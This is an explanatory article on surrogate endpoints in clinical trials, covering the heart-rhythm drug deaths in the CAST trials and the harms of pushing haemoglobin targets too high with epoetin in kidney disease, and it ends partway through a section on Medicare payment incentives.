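# What medicine learned when survival targets diverged from patient welfare

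## What medicine measures and what patients want

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that a trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Trials may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, bone density instead of fractures, or tumour size instead of length of life. Regulators license many drugs based on such measures, and doctors routinely use them to adjust treatment. Some surrogates are reliable, but others have failed badly. For example, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack turned out to raise the death rate. Counting deaths directly avoids that kind of mistake, but length of life is only one part of patient welfare, meaning how well a patient's life goes for that patient, and a treatment can extend life by months while making it worse for the patient.

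### Trials and their endpoints

A randomised trial assigns patients to groups by chance. One group gets the new treatment, and another gets the existing treatment or a placebo, which has no active ingredient. Without random assignment, sicker patients might end up on one drug and healthier patients on another, so a difference in results could reflect the patients' health as well as the drugs. With enough patients, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, including things nobody recorded.

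Before a trial starts, researchers choose an endpoint, the outcome by which they will judge whether the treatment works. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, 2016), a glossary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health, requires them to define exactly what they will assess, when, and with which tools. It reserves the term "clinical outcome" for how a person feels, functions or survives. It defines a biomarker as a measurable sign of the body's state, such as blood sugar or an irregular heartbeat, and specifies that a biomarker "is not a measure of how an individual feels, functions, or survives". Most surrogate endpoints are biomarkers that researchers use as endpoints.

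Overall survival is the time from entering a trial until death from any cause. If a cancer drug shrinks tumours but also causes fatal heart problems, those deaths count against it. For this reason the FDA's *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies, treats overall survival as a measure of both benefit and safety, and as the gold standard in cancer trials. It is also hard to get wrong, because death is unambiguous, while two radiologists can disagree about whether a tumour has grown.

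Trials usually summarise survival with a hazard ratio, the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the other. Suppose 100 patients with a fast-moving cancer get the standard drug and 100 get a new one. Each month, 10% of the surviving patients die on the standard drug and 8% on the new one. The hazard ratio is 8 divided by 10, or 0.8. A ratio above 1 would mean a higher death rate on the new drug. After a year, about 28 patients are alive on the standard drug and 37 on the new one. Median survival, the time by which half the patients have died, is roughly 6.6 months on the standard drug and 8.3 months on the new one.

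The ratio alone doesn't show how large the benefit is. If the monthly death rates were 1% and 0.8%, the hazard ratio would still be 0.8, but after a year 91 patients in 100 would be alive instead of 89. Using a single ratio also assumes that the drug's relative effect stays the same over time. If a drug kills some patients early and helps the rest later, the ratio averages the two effects, and early results can be misleading.

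Chance also makes the estimate uncertain. In the fast-moving cancer, about 135 of the 200 patients die within the year, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of hazard ratios reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about 0.57 to 1.12. That range covers anything from a large benefit to a modest harm, and narrowing it would require data on more deaths.

### Why trials use substitutes

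By the usual formula, a trial needs about 630 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a true hazard ratio of 0.8. Reaching that number within a year would take about 930 patients in the fast-moving cancer and more than 6,000 in the disease that kills 1% a month. A biomarker trial can be smaller because every participant contributes a measurement. *Can measurements show if a treatment works?*, from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (2020), explains that heart attacks are rare, so researchers must follow many people to see a difference between groups, whereas a blood pressure trial can show an effect with few.

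Cancer researchers often use progression-free survival, the time until the cancer measurably worsens or the patient dies, whichever comes first. It arrives sooner. *Value of Adaptive Trials and Surrogate Endpoints for Clinical Decision-Making* cites a study of metastatic breast cancer in which median overall survival was 21.6 months and median progression-free survival 7.1 months. The saving for a whole trial is smaller than those figures suggest. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points*, examined 107 cancer drugs with 188 approved uses. Compared with trials that used overall survival, those that used progression-free survival were shorter by an average of 11 months, and those that used response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, by 19 months. Chen and colleagues put the cost of waiting for survival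 results at about 12% more time in the development of a drug. Recruiting patients takes time whatever the endpoint, which is probably part of why the figure is so modest. (The comparison is also between different drugs in different cancers, so it's an estimate of the saving and not a measurement of it.)

Besides saving time and money, an earlier endpoint can give a more precise estimate of a treatment's effect than survival does. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, an editorial for cancer researchers, gives two reasons. In head and neck cancer, many patients die of other causes, and those deaths dilute any difference between the treatments. Patients whose cancer returns also usually go on to other drugs, which may even out survival between the groups.

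When the first HIV drugs appeared, doctors knew that the number of immune cells in the blood fell as the disease advanced, and that the drugs made the number rise. No trial had yet shown that fewer people taking them developed AIDS or died. Regulators approved the drugs anyway, because the disease moved fast and patients had no alternative. The FDA's accelerated approval programme grew out of that emergency in 1992; Fortune (2024) reported that 85% of its approvals now go to cancer drugs. Under the programme, a company can sell a drug if its effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, but must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. If strong trial evidence shows that an effect on a surrogate predicts a specific benefit, the surrogate is considered "validated" and can support ordinary approval with no further trial of the benefit itself.

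Drug approvals now routinely rely on substitutes. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency based 45% of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 on a surrogate endpoint. A study of 385 US cancer drug approvals, reported in Al-Faruque's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (2026), found that the share with overall survival as the main endpoint fell from 40% in 2006–2010 to 18.7% in 2021–2025, while the share with response rate rose from 10% to 42.6%. The FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept, but as FAS's *Confirming Hope* notes, the table doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is for each one.

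### Two gaps

A treatment can go wrong between the biomarker and survival, or between survival and welfare. These are separate problems and they need different evidence.

Whether a biomarker predicts survival is a factual question. Ellenberg's example is diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone for prostate cancer. In trials that the US Veterans Administration ran between 1960 and 1975, high doses shrank tumours and delayed the disease more than a low dose or a placebo did. But patients on the low dose or the placebo lived longer, almost certainly because the drug damaged the heart. Anyone looking only at tumours would have picked the worse treatment. Researchers can avoid this mistake by continuing to follow patients and counting the deaths, which is simple in principle but slow.

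A trial can measure overall survival perfectly without showing whether the extra time was worth having to the people who got it. A treatment that relieves pain or restores movement can also be worth a great deal without extending life. To learn how a treatment affects patients' welfare, researchers need patient-reported outcomes, which are reports of symptoms, function or quality of life that come directly from the patient. They also need some view of what makes a life go well to decide which reports to collect and how to weigh them against longer survival.

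Progression-free survival doesn't fit neatly into either of the two gaps, and specialists disagree about it. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* classes it as a direct measure of clinical benefit. Paolo Bruzzi, in *The great debate at “Melanoma Bridge 2018”*, was stricter, arguing that patients seek treatment to live longer or better, and that a delay in tumour growth has value only on the assumption that it leads to one or the other. Bruzzi's position seems the safer default. A growing tumour often causes symptoms, so delaying its growth may well help, but researchers can check whether it did in a given trial by asking the patients.

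### Three accounts of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasant experience outweighs unpleasant experience. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person's preferences are satisfied, and some count only the preferences the person would have if fully informed. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Their lists often include knowledge and friendship, and in medicine independence and relationships are natural additions. Each view has a well-known difficulty. Hedonism implies that a lifetime of pleasant illusions produced by a machine would be as good as a real life with the same pleasures. A simple desire theory implies that a person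 gains by acquiring an addiction that gives no pleasure, as long as the drug is always available. Critics of objective lists complain that somebody else is deciding what is good for the patient. The threefold division is a convention, and some philosophers dispute it.

The accounts can rank the same treatment differently. For example, a retired teacher of 79 might have advanced cancer and live alone. Without chemotherapy she can expect to live about six months, mostly comfortable and at home. With it she can expect about ten months, but she will be sick and exhausted for most of them and will have to move in with her son's family. Her grandson graduates in eight months, and she wants to be there more than anything else.

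If the six comfortable months contain a better balance of pleasure over pain than the ten hard ones, a hedonist should advise against chemotherapy. A desire theorist should advise for it if the patient's wish holds up once she understands what the treatment will be like. Chemotherapy would take away her independence but give her four more months with her family, so an objective list theorist cannot advise her until someone sets the weights of those goods. If overall survival is the only criterion, she should have chemotherapy because ten months is longer than six. Health economists combine length and quality of life in one figure, the quality-adjusted life year, which also requires someone to choose weights.

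Often the disagreement makes no practical difference. If a drug shortens a patient's life and makes it more painful, against the patient's wishes and with no gain on any plausible list of goods, it is bad for the patient on all three accounts. The disagreement starts to matter when a treatment prolongs life but sacrifices something else.

### Measures that predict and measures one can push

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once it becomes a target. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary for researchers, gives the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Read literally, that is too strong, because doctors have aimed at lower blood pressure for decades and lowering it still prevents strokes.

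Goodhart's law usually describes people who change their behaviour because they are being measured, as hospitals can when they have a score to protect. Blood cells and tumours have no such motive, so when a biomarker fails as a target, the reason is normally causal (later writers divide Goodhart failures into four kinds, only one of which is gaming). A measure predicts an outcome if people with different readings tend to have different outcomes. A doctor can safely target the measure only if changing it with the particular treatment in use also changes the outcome. Even an excellent predictor can fail this test, for instance when the disease affects both the reading and survival but the drug changes only the reading.

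The immune-cell count in HIV was an early example of the difference. A low count of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys, was a well-documented predictor of illness and death. Yet when a large placebo-controlled trial gave the drug zidovudine to infected people without symptoms, it changed the count but had no effect on the progress of the disease or on mortality. Ellenberg concluded in 1993 that the count was a doubtful basis for judging treatments, though doctors had good reason to use it to follow a patient's illness.

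The International Conference on Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug trials across countries, therefore looks for three kinds of evidence, summarised in *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. The link between surrogate and outcome should be biologically plausible, the surrogate should predict the outcome in population studies, and clinical trials should show that treatment effects on the surrogate correspond to treatment effects on the outcome. Plausibility and prediction are fairly easy to establish and easy to mistake for sufficient evidence, but only the trial evidence tests whether changing the surrogate helps patients. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 randomised trials in which 17% had a surrogate as their main outcome, and only a third of those discussed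 whether it was valid.

Blood pressure meets all three criteria. Lowering it does not in itself relieve symptoms or improve daily function. The case for lowering it rests on many trials of different drugs, in which lower pressure went with fewer strokes. The range of drugs matters because a surrogate that works for one kind of treatment may fail for another that acts on the body differently. The FDA warns that a therapy may improve even a validated surrogate and still prove useless or harmful in a new setting, usually because the therapy has other effects that the surrogate doesn't reflect.

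Those other effects can also be beneficial. In a trial of interferon gamma for chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, the drug strongly protected patients against serious bacterial infections. The laboratory markers that researchers had expected to explain the benefit did not change, so a trial that relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the drug did not work.

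## Heart-rhythm drugs that suppressed the warning sign and raised deaths

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle, and many survivors then have extra heartbeats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. Most patients don't notice them, but a portable recorder detects them. By the early 1980s cardiologists knew that patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, when the lower chambers beat chaotically and stop pumping blood. *Does ventricular ectopic activity predict mortality in survivors of acute myocardial infarction?* drew on day-long recordings from 3,290 survivors in a trial of beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Of the 1,640 patients on placebo, 163 died over about two years, 76 of them suddenly, and extra beats predicted death independently of other risk factors.

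Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed most of the extra beats. The reasoning at the time, as the cardiologist Mike Lauer describes it in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), was that extra beats meant a higher risk of sudden death, so drugs that suppressed them should reduce that risk. The FDA had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), an editorial for doctors, says they had also become extremely popular for suppressing benign extra beats, and that journal advertisements played down the danger that the drugs could themselves disturb the rhythm. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

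Nobody had shown that these people lived longer. When the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) proposed to find out, many doctors felt that a placebo group would be unethical, Lauer recalls, because the drugs so obviously worked. Withholding a drug known to save lives would indeed be hard to defend. But what doctors knew was that the drugs suppressed extra beats. The first systematic review of trials of such drugs, in 1983, had turned up no evidence of fewer deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. (It later emerged that some trials pointing to lethal effects had gone unreported for commercial reasons.)

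The record of the NHLBI's pilot study in CDEK, a drug-trial database, lists four possible reasons why earlier trials had shown no benefit: the wrong drugs, too few patients, the wrong patients, or no effect of rhythm treatment on mortality. The pilot randomised 502 patients to one of four drugs or a placebo. It was too small to determine whether the drugs affected mortality, but it helped the institute choose drugs for a full trial.

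### Only patients in whom the drug had worked

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987. According to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients had to have at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. Their ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pumps out, had to be 55% or less if their heart attack was within the past 90 days, or 40% or less if it was earlier.

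In a run-in before the main comparison, doctors openly gave each patient encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and checked the recordings. Patients went forward only if a drug removed at least 80% of their extra beats and 90% of their short runs of rapid beats. Of the 2,309 patients who had entered the run-in by March 1989, 1,727 passed. Researchers then randomly assigned them to continue on the active drug or switch to a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

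During the run-in, every patient in the comparison had responded to treatment as doctors wanted, so too few responses could not explain the drugs' failure to save lives. The run-in also removed many of the people who reacted badly in the first days, which biased the trial in the drugs' favour.

Patients on placebo had passed the same run-in, so the trial compared responders on the drug with responders on placebo. This separated the drug's effect from the good prospects of the people who responded to it. In a later analysis of CAST and its successor, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower rate of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than those whose extra beats were hard to suppress. The rate was still about a third lower after adjustment for other differences. A doctor in ordinary practice would therefore have seen that patients who responded to the drug tended to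 do well, and could easily have credited the drug.

### The deaths

On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the data, and within weeks the NHLBI stopped the encainide and flecainide part. The *Preliminary report* (1989), published that August, gave the results after an average of 10 months. Of 730 patients on either drug, 56 had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). They were 3.6 times as likely (1.7 to 8.5) to have an arrhythmic death or a non-fatal cardiac arrest, with 33 cases against 9 on placebo.

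The final report in 1991 covered 43 more patients and 11 more deaths. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated for ten months. The final report divided the deaths by cause:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
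|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Secondary accounts often mix up the two papers or their figures. For example, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives a relative risk of 2.5 with an interval of 1.7 to 8.5, which combines the ratio for all deaths with the interval for arrhythmic events.

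The counts by cause are also less reliable than the totals. Between the two papers, total deaths rose by 7 on the drugs and 4 on placebo, while deaths attributed to arrhythmia rose by at least 10 and 7. The investigators must therefore have attributed at least three deaths in each group to arrhythmia in 1991 that they had not in 1989. Deciding why a heart patient died takes judgement, but the drugs also did worse on deaths from any cause in both papers.

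Non-fatal problems, including fainting, heart failure, angina and rhythm disturbances, were about equally common in the two groups, so a trial that tracked only extra beats and side effects would probably have reported that both drugs were effective and well tolerated.

Some cardiologists found the result hard to believe. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, pointed out that the drug companies' earlier records covered more than 3,000 patients and showed no sign of such harm. They also noted that CAST's placebo patients had an unusually low rate of arrhythmic death, about the same as the rate among heart attack survivors without arrhythmia in older trials. If that low rate was due to chance, the drugs would look worse than they were.

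The run-in accounts for at least part of the low rate. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)* (Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues, 1991) reports on 318 patients who survived the run-in but did not enter the main comparison, most of them because the drugs had failed to suppress their extra beats or had caused adverse events. These patients were older and sicker, and 8.5% of them died or needed resuscitation, against 4% of placebo patients. The difference was no longer significant once the two groups were matched for health. Both arms of the trial had gone through the same selection, so the selection can't explain the gap between them. Extra deaths would be hard to notice in the companies' records without a similar group off the drug, because deaths are common among people with bad hearts.

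### Moricizine and the first two weeks

Moricizine had shown no significant excess of deaths by 1989, so the investigators continued with it alone as CAST-II. They sought patients at higher risk, who had more to gain. Among other changes, they limited enrolment to between 4 and 90 days after the heart attack (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

In the first trial, everyone took a drug during the run-in, so there was no comparison group for deaths in the first days of treatment. CAST-II added one by randomising patients for those first 14 days. Of 665 patients starting moricizine, 17 died or had a cardiac arrest, against 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment, and the investigators stopped the trial early. The numbers are small, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3 times in 1,000.

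The long-term results were much less clear. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) lists 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.40). The investigators called the drug "not only ineffective but also harmful". The evidence of harm comes from the first two weeks. The long-term data support only the claim that it was ineffective, as does a calculation that the trial had less than an 8% chance of showing a survival benefit if it ran to the end. Patients on moricizine also reported less social activity and less contentment with life than those on placebo.

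### Marker or cause

CAST is a standard example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate measure that is associated with better outcomes but still makes the outcomes worse. There are two possible explanations.

One explanation is that the extra beats were a marker of damaged heart muscle. The damage also produces fatal rhythms, so the beats could accompany those rhythms without doing any harm themselves. Beta blockers fit this explanation well. Another kind of drug suppressed the beats and raised deaths, but Maloney noted that beta blockers improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats.

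The drugs themselves must have done harm, because deaths more than doubled, and removing the extra beats should have made no difference if they were only a marker. Both drugs slow the electrical signal that spreads through the heart. In muscle that is short of blood, the signal is already slow, and slowing it further can let it circle back and set off the chaotic rhythm the drugs were meant to prevent.

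Two lines of evidence support this. In *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues divided CAST's patients by type of heart attack. Some attacks leave mostly scar, while non-Q-wave attacks tend to leave more living muscle with a poor blood supply. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* gives the relative risks as 8.7 after non-Q-wave attacks and 1.7 after the others, and interprets the difference as a sign that the drugs interact with blood-starved muscle and not with scar. The second line of evidence comes from dog experiments reviewed in *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*. Flecainide set off dangerous rhythms at ordinary treatment concentrations when the blood supply had just been cut, but only at about 20 times those concentrations in hearts with a healed injury.

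This would also explain some odd features of the trial. Doctors expected drug-induced arrhythmias soon after the first dose, yet Pratt and Moye found the excess deaths spread over the whole follow-up, which fits a danger that arises whenever the heart's blood supply fails. Many of the extra non-arrhythmic deaths followed a new heart attack with shock (11 on the drugs, 3 on placebo). Still, the final report called the mechanism unknown, and the analysis by type of heart attack relies on small groups, with fewer than a hundred deaths in total.

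CAST alone cannot show that the extra beats were harmless, because the trial would have looked the same if suppressing them had prevented a few deaths while the drugs caused many more. *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia* (Denes, Gillis and colleagues, 1991) examined the link between extra beats and death within each group. Patients with more extra beats were more likely to die if they were taking the drugs, but not if they were taking placebo. The placebo group had only 26 events, so the analysis could have missed a modest link there, but the pattern suggests that frequent extra beats were mainly a marker of which patients the drugs were most likely to kill.

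### Estimates of the total toll

Popular accounts give very high estimates of deaths from these drugs in ordinary practice. *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate of tens of thousands a year in the United States in the late 1980s, more than the number of Americans killed in action in the whole Vietnam War. The journalist Thomas Moore claimed in *Deadly Medicine* that there were more than 50,000 deaths over two years, a lower annual rate than the Vietnam comparison implies.

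No one counted these deaths, so estimates apply CAST's excess death rate to patients outside the trial and vary with how many are included. In CAST, 95% of placebo patients and 90% of treated patients were alive after a year. If all 200,000 users of encainide and flecainide had faced that extra 5% risk of death, the two drugs would have caused about 10,000 deaths a year. But many users had other rhythm problems, often without a previous heart attack. If a third of them resembled CAST's patients, the figure would be around 3,300. Moore's figure of 25,000 a year requires including older rhythm drugs, such as quinidine, and assuming that they also killed people at a substantial rate, which no trial like CAST had tested.

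Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, checked Moore's claim against national statistics. Coronary death rates fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, and did not rise when sales of the two drugs peaked. They calculated that an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have shown up clearly.

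That is good evidence against a huge death toll from the new drugs, but it doesn't show that rhythm drugs as a whole were safe. Anderson and colleagues also found that total sales of this class of drugs had been falling slightly before CAST, so encainide and flecainide were largely replacing older drugs. Any deaths the older drugs caused were already part of the trend in deaths. A toll in the low thousands a year from the two new drugs fits both CAST and the national figures, but it is a guess.

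### After the trial

Many doctors learned of the result from newspapers and television at about the same time as their patients, who soon called them in alarm. The Ohio State Medical Association drafted an emergency resolution asking agencies to inform physicians first. Maloney, speaking for the agencies, said that alerting doctors separately would have taken months and might have led to more deaths.

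Sales of encainide and flecainide fell by 75%. Doctors were slower to give up older drugs of the same broad class, and combined sales of the older drugs and these two fell by only 12% in 1990. AHRQ's *Doctors are prescribing fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s* reports that US prescriptions for the class fell from 5.5 million in 1995 to 2.4 million in 2000, and that internists and family doctors prescribed more of these drugs than cardiologists did.

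Flecainide is still used for other rhythm disorders, and cardiologists disagree about whether they have applied CAST too widely. Guidelines advise against the drug in most kinds of structural heart disease, including for patients with thickened or weakened hearts who have never had a heart attack. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that no relevant data support extending the CAST result to these patients. About eight in ten CAST patients had joined soon after a heart attack, and few had undergone the procedures that now routinely reopen blocked arteries. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues much the same. The 1989 paper had left open whether the result applied to other patients. If the danger comes from heart muscle starved of blood, some of the patients now excluded may well be safe on flecainide, but confirming that would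 take another trial that counts deaths.

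## Blood targets pushed too far in kidney disease and diabetes

The extra heartbeats in CAST were mainly a warning sign, so removing them did patients no good. Anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells, directly causes fatigue, weakness and poor concentration, and patients with severe anaemia feel much better when doctors treat it. High blood sugar damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years. Doctors had good reason to treat both conditions, but trying to bring the laboratory value all the way to normal caused problems.

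### Why doctors aimed for a normal blood count

Healthy kidneys produce erythropoietin, a hormone that prompts the bone marrow to make red blood cells. Failing kidneys produce too little, so nearly everyone on dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, is anaemic. Doctors track anaemia by measuring either haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, in grams per decilitre (g/dL), or haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume taken up by red cells. The haematocrit number is roughly three times the haemoglobin number.

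Until 1989, the main treatment for anemia in kidney disease was blood transfusion, which can transmit disease and complicate a later transplant. Epoetin, a manufactured version of the hormone erythropoietin, let many patients avoid transfusions. *The Effect of Bundled Payments on Provider Behavior and Patient Outcomes* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2022) cites early studies in which patients on the drug also reported better appetite, activity and well-being.

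Transfusions had typically raised the haematocrit to about 30%, compared with about 40% in healthy people. Epoetin made it practical to close the gap. One argument for doing so was that patients in observational studies with haemoglobin above 12 g/dL had fewer heart complications and deaths. The other was that it would improve quality of life. By 1994 the drug's FDA-approved label listed improvements in "life satisfaction, and happiness", according to *Anema Drugs Made Billions, But at What Cost?* (2012), a Washington Post investigation syndicated in The Fiscal Times.

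### Four trials of higher targets

Four large trials tested whether higher haemoglobin targets helped patients. The first enrolled dialysis patients with heart disease, and the other three enrolled people with kidney disease who did not yet need dialysis. In one of these trials, TREAT, the comparison group took a placebo and received the active drug, darbepoetin (a longer-acting relative of epoetin), only if their haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL.

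| Trial | Patients | Haemoglobin target, g/dL | Main result, higher v lower target | Quality of life at the higher target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit (1998) | 1,233 | about 14 v 10 | 183 v 150 deaths | No gain in physical function |
| CHOIR (2006) | 1,432 | 13.5 v 11.3 | 125 v 97 deaths or major heart events or strokes | No extra gain |
| CREATE (2006) | 603 | 13–15 v 10.5–11.5 | 58 v 47 cardiovascular events | Better, with the gain narrowing by year 2 |
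| TREAT (2009) | 4,038 | about 13 v placebo | 632 v 602 deaths or cardiovascular events | Slightly less fatigue |

In the Normal Hematocrit Trial, about 30% of patients in the higher-hematocrit group died, against 24% in the lower group, or one extra death for every 19 patients. The investigators stopped the trial early, but the risk ratio for death or heart attack was 1.3 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 1.9, which is compatible with no effect (Besarab, 1998, *The effects of normal as compared with low hematocrit values in patients*).

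Daniel Coyne, a kidney specialist who had once been a paid speaker for the drug's maker, Amgen, used a freedom of information request to get the trial report that the FDA held. The request took three and a half years. Coyne (2012), in *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin*, found that the ordinary 95% interval for the same comparison was 1.06 to 1.56, which is statistically significant by the usual standard. For death alone the ratio was 1.27 (1.04 to 1.54). The published interval was wider because it had been adjusted for repeated looks at the data, which made it close to a 99.9% interval. That adjustment helps keep researchers from declaring success because of early chance results, but it is a poor reason to play down extra deaths.

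The 1998 paper also said that physical function improved with higher haematocrit. This was true of patients who reached higher values, but patients assigned to the higher target did no better than those assigned to the lower one (p = 0.88). Four of the authors later said that they had not meant to mislead and that the quality-of-life result was a "victim of editing". They also said they had chosen the statistical method with input from the journal's editors and a statistician.

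CHOIR's investigators also stopped their trial early, because the higher target had less than a 5% chance of showing a benefit by the planned end. Singh, Szczech and colleagues (2006), in *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease*, reported a hazard ratio of 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74) for the combined endpoint in the higher-target group. Deaths and admissions for heart failure accounted for most of the events, though neither differed significantly between the groups on its own. The trial had some weaknesses. Patients and doctors knew who was in which group, 38% of patients left the trial without having had an event, and more people in the higher-target group had a history of high blood pressure or bypass surgery.

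*Normalization of hemoglobin level in patients with chronic kidney disease and anemia* (2006) reports a hazard ratio of 0.78 from the CREATE trial, comparing the lower hemoglobin target with the higher one. The ratio is easy to misread because the higher-target group had more events. Comparing the higher target with the lower one gives a ratio of about 1.28, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.89, so CREATE on its own shows neither harm nor safety. However, more patients in the higher-target group needed dialysis (127 against 111).

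TREAT was the largest of the four trials and gave the clearest result on strokes. *A trial of darbepoetin alfa in type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease* (Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues, 2009) reported 101 strokes on the drug and 53 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 1.92 (1.38 to 2.68). Transfusions were needed by 297 patients on the drug and 496 on placebo. For every 100 patients treated, that is about 2.4 extra strokes and 10 fewer people transfused. Overall deaths and cardiovascular events were about the same in both groups.

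### The target, the dose and the blood count

Within each group of the Normal Hematocrit Trial, patients with higher haematocrits were less likely to die. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) notes that none of the randomised trials had found more deaths among patients who reached higher haemoglobin levels than others in their group. A doctor comparing patients in one clinic would therefore have seen those with the highest levels do best, much as doctors saw good results in people whose extra heartbeats were easy to suppress. The likely reason is that healthier patients respond better to the drug, while very sick patients stay anaemic even on large doses.

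The trials compared haemoglobin targets, and doctors gave whatever dose was needed to reach them. In CHOIR the higher-target group received nearly twice as much epoetin (11,215 units a week against 6,276) and still reached an average of only 12.6 g/dL. The harm might have come from the thicker blood, the drug, or, in the 1998 trial, the extra intravenous iron given to the higher-target group. Later analyses of dose had conflicting results, because doctors give the largest doses to the patients who respond worst. The evidence against aiming for 13 g/dL or more with these drugs is therefore strong, but it doesn't show that a haemoglobin of 13 g/dL is dangerous for someone who reaches it easily.

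*Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* used the records of 8,628 British patients to imitate a trial that capped the dose. Compared with a haemoglobin target of 9.5 to 11.5 g/dL, a target of 10.5 to 12.5 did not increase deaths (hazard ratio 0.92, interval 0.75 to 1.12). For a target of 12.5 to 14.5, the ratio was 1.20 (0.94 to 1.54), so it is unclear whether that target increased deaths.

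The evidence on quality of life is also mixed. In CREATE, patients at the higher target had larger gains on all the reported scales after one year, but only in general health and vitality after two, according to *Reporting of patient-reported outcomes (PROs) in randomized controlled trials of anemia treatments*. A 96-week trial in relatively healthy dialysis patients found a clinically meaningful gain in energy at hemoglobin levels of 13.5 to 14.5 g/dL, and death rates were low in both groups (The Doctor's Channel, *Normalized hemoglobin levels increase vitality in hemodialysis patients*). But Wyatt and Drueke (2016) discuss an updated meta-analysis of randomised trials that found no significant improvement overall (*Higher hemoglobin levels and quality of life in patients with advanced chronic*).

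Some patients may still feel better at a higher haemoglobin level, and a person exhausted by anaemia could reasonably accept some added risk of a stroke for more energy. International kidney guidelines from 2012, summarised in *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents in the Management of Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease or*, suggest an upper limit of 11.5 g/dL for maintenance treatment, with exceptions for patients whose quality of life improves above it and who are prepared to take the risk.

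### What clinics were paid to do

Medicare, the US public insurer that covers most dialysis patients, at first paid a flat $40 each time a clinic gave epoetin, so clinics made more money from small doses. The Inspector General's office warned of a "strong incentive to treat more patients with a low dosage level" and recommended paying by the unit, the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported. Medicare did so from 1991, and clinics then made more money from larger doses. By the late 1990s, Medicare was paying $10 per 1,000 units, about $1 more than the drug cost to buy, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of EPOGEN Reimbursement*.

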